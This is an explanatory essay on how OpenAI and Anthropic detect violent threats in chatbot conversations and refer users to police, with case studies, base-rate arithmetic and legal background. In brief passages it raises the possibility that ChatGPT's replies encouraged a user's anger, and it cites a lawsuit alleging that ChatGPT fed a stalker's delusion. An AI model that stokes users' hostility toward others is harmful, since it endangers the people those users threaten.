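OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) is mainly about how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. OpenAI explains in one paragraph that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their chats to a small team that can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may tell the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to them, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

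A chat about killing a neighbour is as private as one about suicide, but the neighbour is in danger and had no part in the conversation, which is a reasonable ground for treating the two cases differently.

The self-harm rule still appears to apply to adults. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. For users at risk of suicide, it describes crisis lines and a planned feature that will let adults name a trusted contact.

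The rule for minors is different. In a September 2025 post, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. The April 2026 post describes alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's, but not what happens if no parent responds, so OpenAI may still call the police about a suicidal teenager. The alerts may also be unreliable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that found them failing.

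### From automated flag to referral

Suppose a man spends several weeks telling ChatGPT how much he hates a former colleague, then asks when her office car park empties. Under the process OpenAI described in April, software would first have to flag his chats. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

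A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the man's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If there is a violation, the company may ban him, and he can appeal. Most bans for violence lead to no further action.

Investigators assess the more serious cases against "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published, and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If they conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not stated a target, a weapon and a time.

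OpenAI's April commitment is broader than its August 2025 one, which said that it "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. In April it said "we notify law enforcement" of imminent and credible risks of harm, and that its criteria were flexible.

Reporting threats to the police depends on stored chats, because a reviewer can't tell whether a remark about, for example, a car park is a threat without reading the weeks of messages before it. If a business customer has zero data retention, OpenAI would normally have no stored chat to refer to the police.

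### Why people review the flags

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent classifier would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier that flags 99% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 other people, so roughly one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

If reviewers then cleared 99% of the false alarms and recognised 90% of the real planners, they would send the police about 1,000 harmless users and 89 planners, so eleven out of twelve referrals would still be wrong. For even half of the referrals to be right, the reviewers would have to clear about 99.9% of the false alarms.

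All these figures are assumptions, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. Errors also cluster in certain kinds of conversation. A classifier is likely to wrongly flag crime novelists, people discussing the news and people venting after a divorce. A human reviewer who reads the whole conversation can often recognise these cases, but can't interview the user or find out whether he owns a gun.

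Reviewers also need time to assess each case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A team in that position will either read cases less carefully or reach some too late.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a former ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

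OpenAI's software had detected the account, and staff had reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, despite its system for catching banned users who return. It reported that account to the police.

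Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. This claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding about the first account. The letter does not describe the contents of the second account or state how long OpenAI kept the chats from either one.

The letter shows that OpenAI noticed the first account eight months before the attack. Its software flagged the account and a person reviewed it, but the case fell below the threshold for reporting it to the police. OpenAI separately failed to detect the second account, and it promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

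O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses. The new criteria may well be better, but the letter gives no estimate of how many other people OpenAI would report under them, or how many of those people would be harmless. It also doesn't show whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

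### Arrests after reports by OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026 a 25-year-old bank analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him. His messages soon turned to threats of rape, murder and suicide, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today report. Another Chinese outlet, 虎嗅网, reports in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) that he planned to wait for her outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she refused to take him back.

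OpenAI's software flagged the chats, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. Federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of the man's messages, and deputies arrested him in May. The bank later dismissed him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and a written threat to kill. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and sentenced him to eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, an EFE news agency report based on court documents, confirms both OpenAI's report to the FBI and the plea.

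This is the strongest documented case for referrals. The man's target was a specific woman, he returned to the plan repeatedly, and he had told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats. She had also saved abusive texts he had sent her, so detectives could compare them with the chats. It is uncertain whether he would have attacked her. 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that he told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none.

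There is less evidence about a case linked to Anthropic. On 26 September 2026 a Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's system flagged the messages and a human review team reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

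Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting. The law applies only if another person could have viewed the threat, so her lawyer might argue that a message to a chatbot does not qualify, or that only Anthropic's reviewers could have seen it. A charge is not a finding of guilt, and the sequence of events is based on what investigators wrote, because Anthropic had not confirmed how it handled the chat when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared.

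### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to the police between July and September, and that these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It reported receiving 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of the year. The company now appears to contact the police about dangerous users far more often than the police contact it about emergencies.

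The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the figure. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that it gives no countries, no arrests or charges, and no earlier quarter for comparison. The announcement also doesn't break the cases down by type or give the number of conversations they came from. The figure doesn't show how many of the reports concerned real plots.

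OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and if he is telling the truth, he was held because his chats were misread.

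His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read the Florida analyst's file said it lacked the replies too. A user's messages alone are poor evidence of intent, because the replies might show that the model had proposed a story or encouraged the user's anger. Police should receive both sides of the conversation whenever the company still has them.

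OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. It plans to release the first one early in 2027, with figures for July to December 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the reports will include "relevant data" and anonymised examples. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police investigated and found baseless.

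### Emergency disclosure and the duty to warn

The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law from 1986, generally bars the online services it covers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of their customers' communications. Under an exception in section 2702 of title 18, a provider may disclose contents if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2026) applies almost the same test in its policy on government requests.

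The exception allows providers to report threats but does not require them to, whereas they must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. It also depends on what the provider honestly believed, so a mistaken report can still be lawful. As 虎嗅网 observed, the Act sets no detailed safety standard for companies, which leaves them to choose their own thresholds.

According to Constantin, Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since September 2026, allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". The emergency exception does not cover property damage alone, so Anthropic would need another ground for disclosure in those cases, such as the user's consent. Its separate policy on government requests uses a narrower standard, imminent physical harm or death. Anthropic should say which of these two standards its reviewers apply when they decide to contact the police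 themselves.

Therapists in many US states work under a stricter rule, which comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or both.

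The comparison with therapy supports some reporting by AI companies, since confidentiality matters at least as much in therapy as with a chatbot, and therapists can still break it when a life is threatened. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can arrange treatment, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript. In *Tarasoff*, the police knew about the threat, but nobody warned the victim. OpenAI's published process covers contacting the police, parents and trusted contacts, but doesn't specify when the company would warn a person whom a user has threatened.

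### Objections and lawsuits

OpenAI responds to concerns about false reports by citing its trained reviewers, its outside experts and the small number of cases that reach the last stage. These protections are real, but they all operate before the referral and out of the user's sight. Someone who loses an account can appeal to OpenAI, but an appeal cannot stop a police visit that is already under way.

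虎嗅网 also objected that users who fear monitoring may hide violent thoughts that someone could otherwise have helped them with. A man who would have told ChatGPT about his rage, and been advised to call a counsellor, may now tell nobody. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for suicide. The objection is weaker for threats against others, because someone else may die if the user stays silent, but it is a good reason to keep the threshold for reporting high. It is unknown how many users censor themselves, though the woman in Florida evidently did not expect anyone to read her chats.

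Some critics regard referrals as searches without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, so a company doesn't normally need a warrant to read chats on its own servers. The amendment would apply if officials had made the company search for them. Political pressure may bring company searches closer to that point. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists a subpoena for OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes. Requesting documents is very different from ordering a company to scan chats, but prosecutors who investigate a company over what it missed give it a strong reason to search more thoroughly.

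OpenAI could fairly argue that publishing its exact criteria would teach attackers what to avoid. It could still publish error rates or let an independent auditor read a sample of closed cases.

Other people complain that OpenAI reports too little. In California, a woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI ignored clear signs that her stalker was dangerous. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account after its software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human team restored the account the next day, after reviewing a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and others that named people he was targeting. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

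A company faces little legal risk for reporting a harmless user in good faith, but it may face a lawsuit or a criminal investigation if it fails to report a user who later kills someone. Over time, this imbalance will probably push OpenAI and its competitors to report more people on weaker evidence. Counts of police referrals and their outcomes would show whether that is happening.

### Altman's proposal for AI privilege

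Altman has argued since June 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve a legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain confidential conversations, such as those between lawyer and client, out of court. He began making this argument while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve chats for The New York Times's lawsuit. In his September 2025 post, he compared the chats to talks with a doctor or a lawyer and said OpenAI was urging policymakers to protect them the same way.

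He accepts exceptions under which automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse and OpenAI could send the gravest risks to human reviewers. His examples were threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, and society-wide harm, such as a major cyberattack. OpenAI already refers the first two to the police, so the privilege would not have helped the Florida analyst. It would mainly stop investigators and litigants, including some who are suing OpenAI, from obtaining chats.

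Altman's version of privilege would reduce courts' access to chats, which would benefit people who confide in a chatbot about a divorce or an illness. But it would leave OpenAI's own access unchanged, whereas a lawyer does not run software over everything clients say to decide which of them to report.
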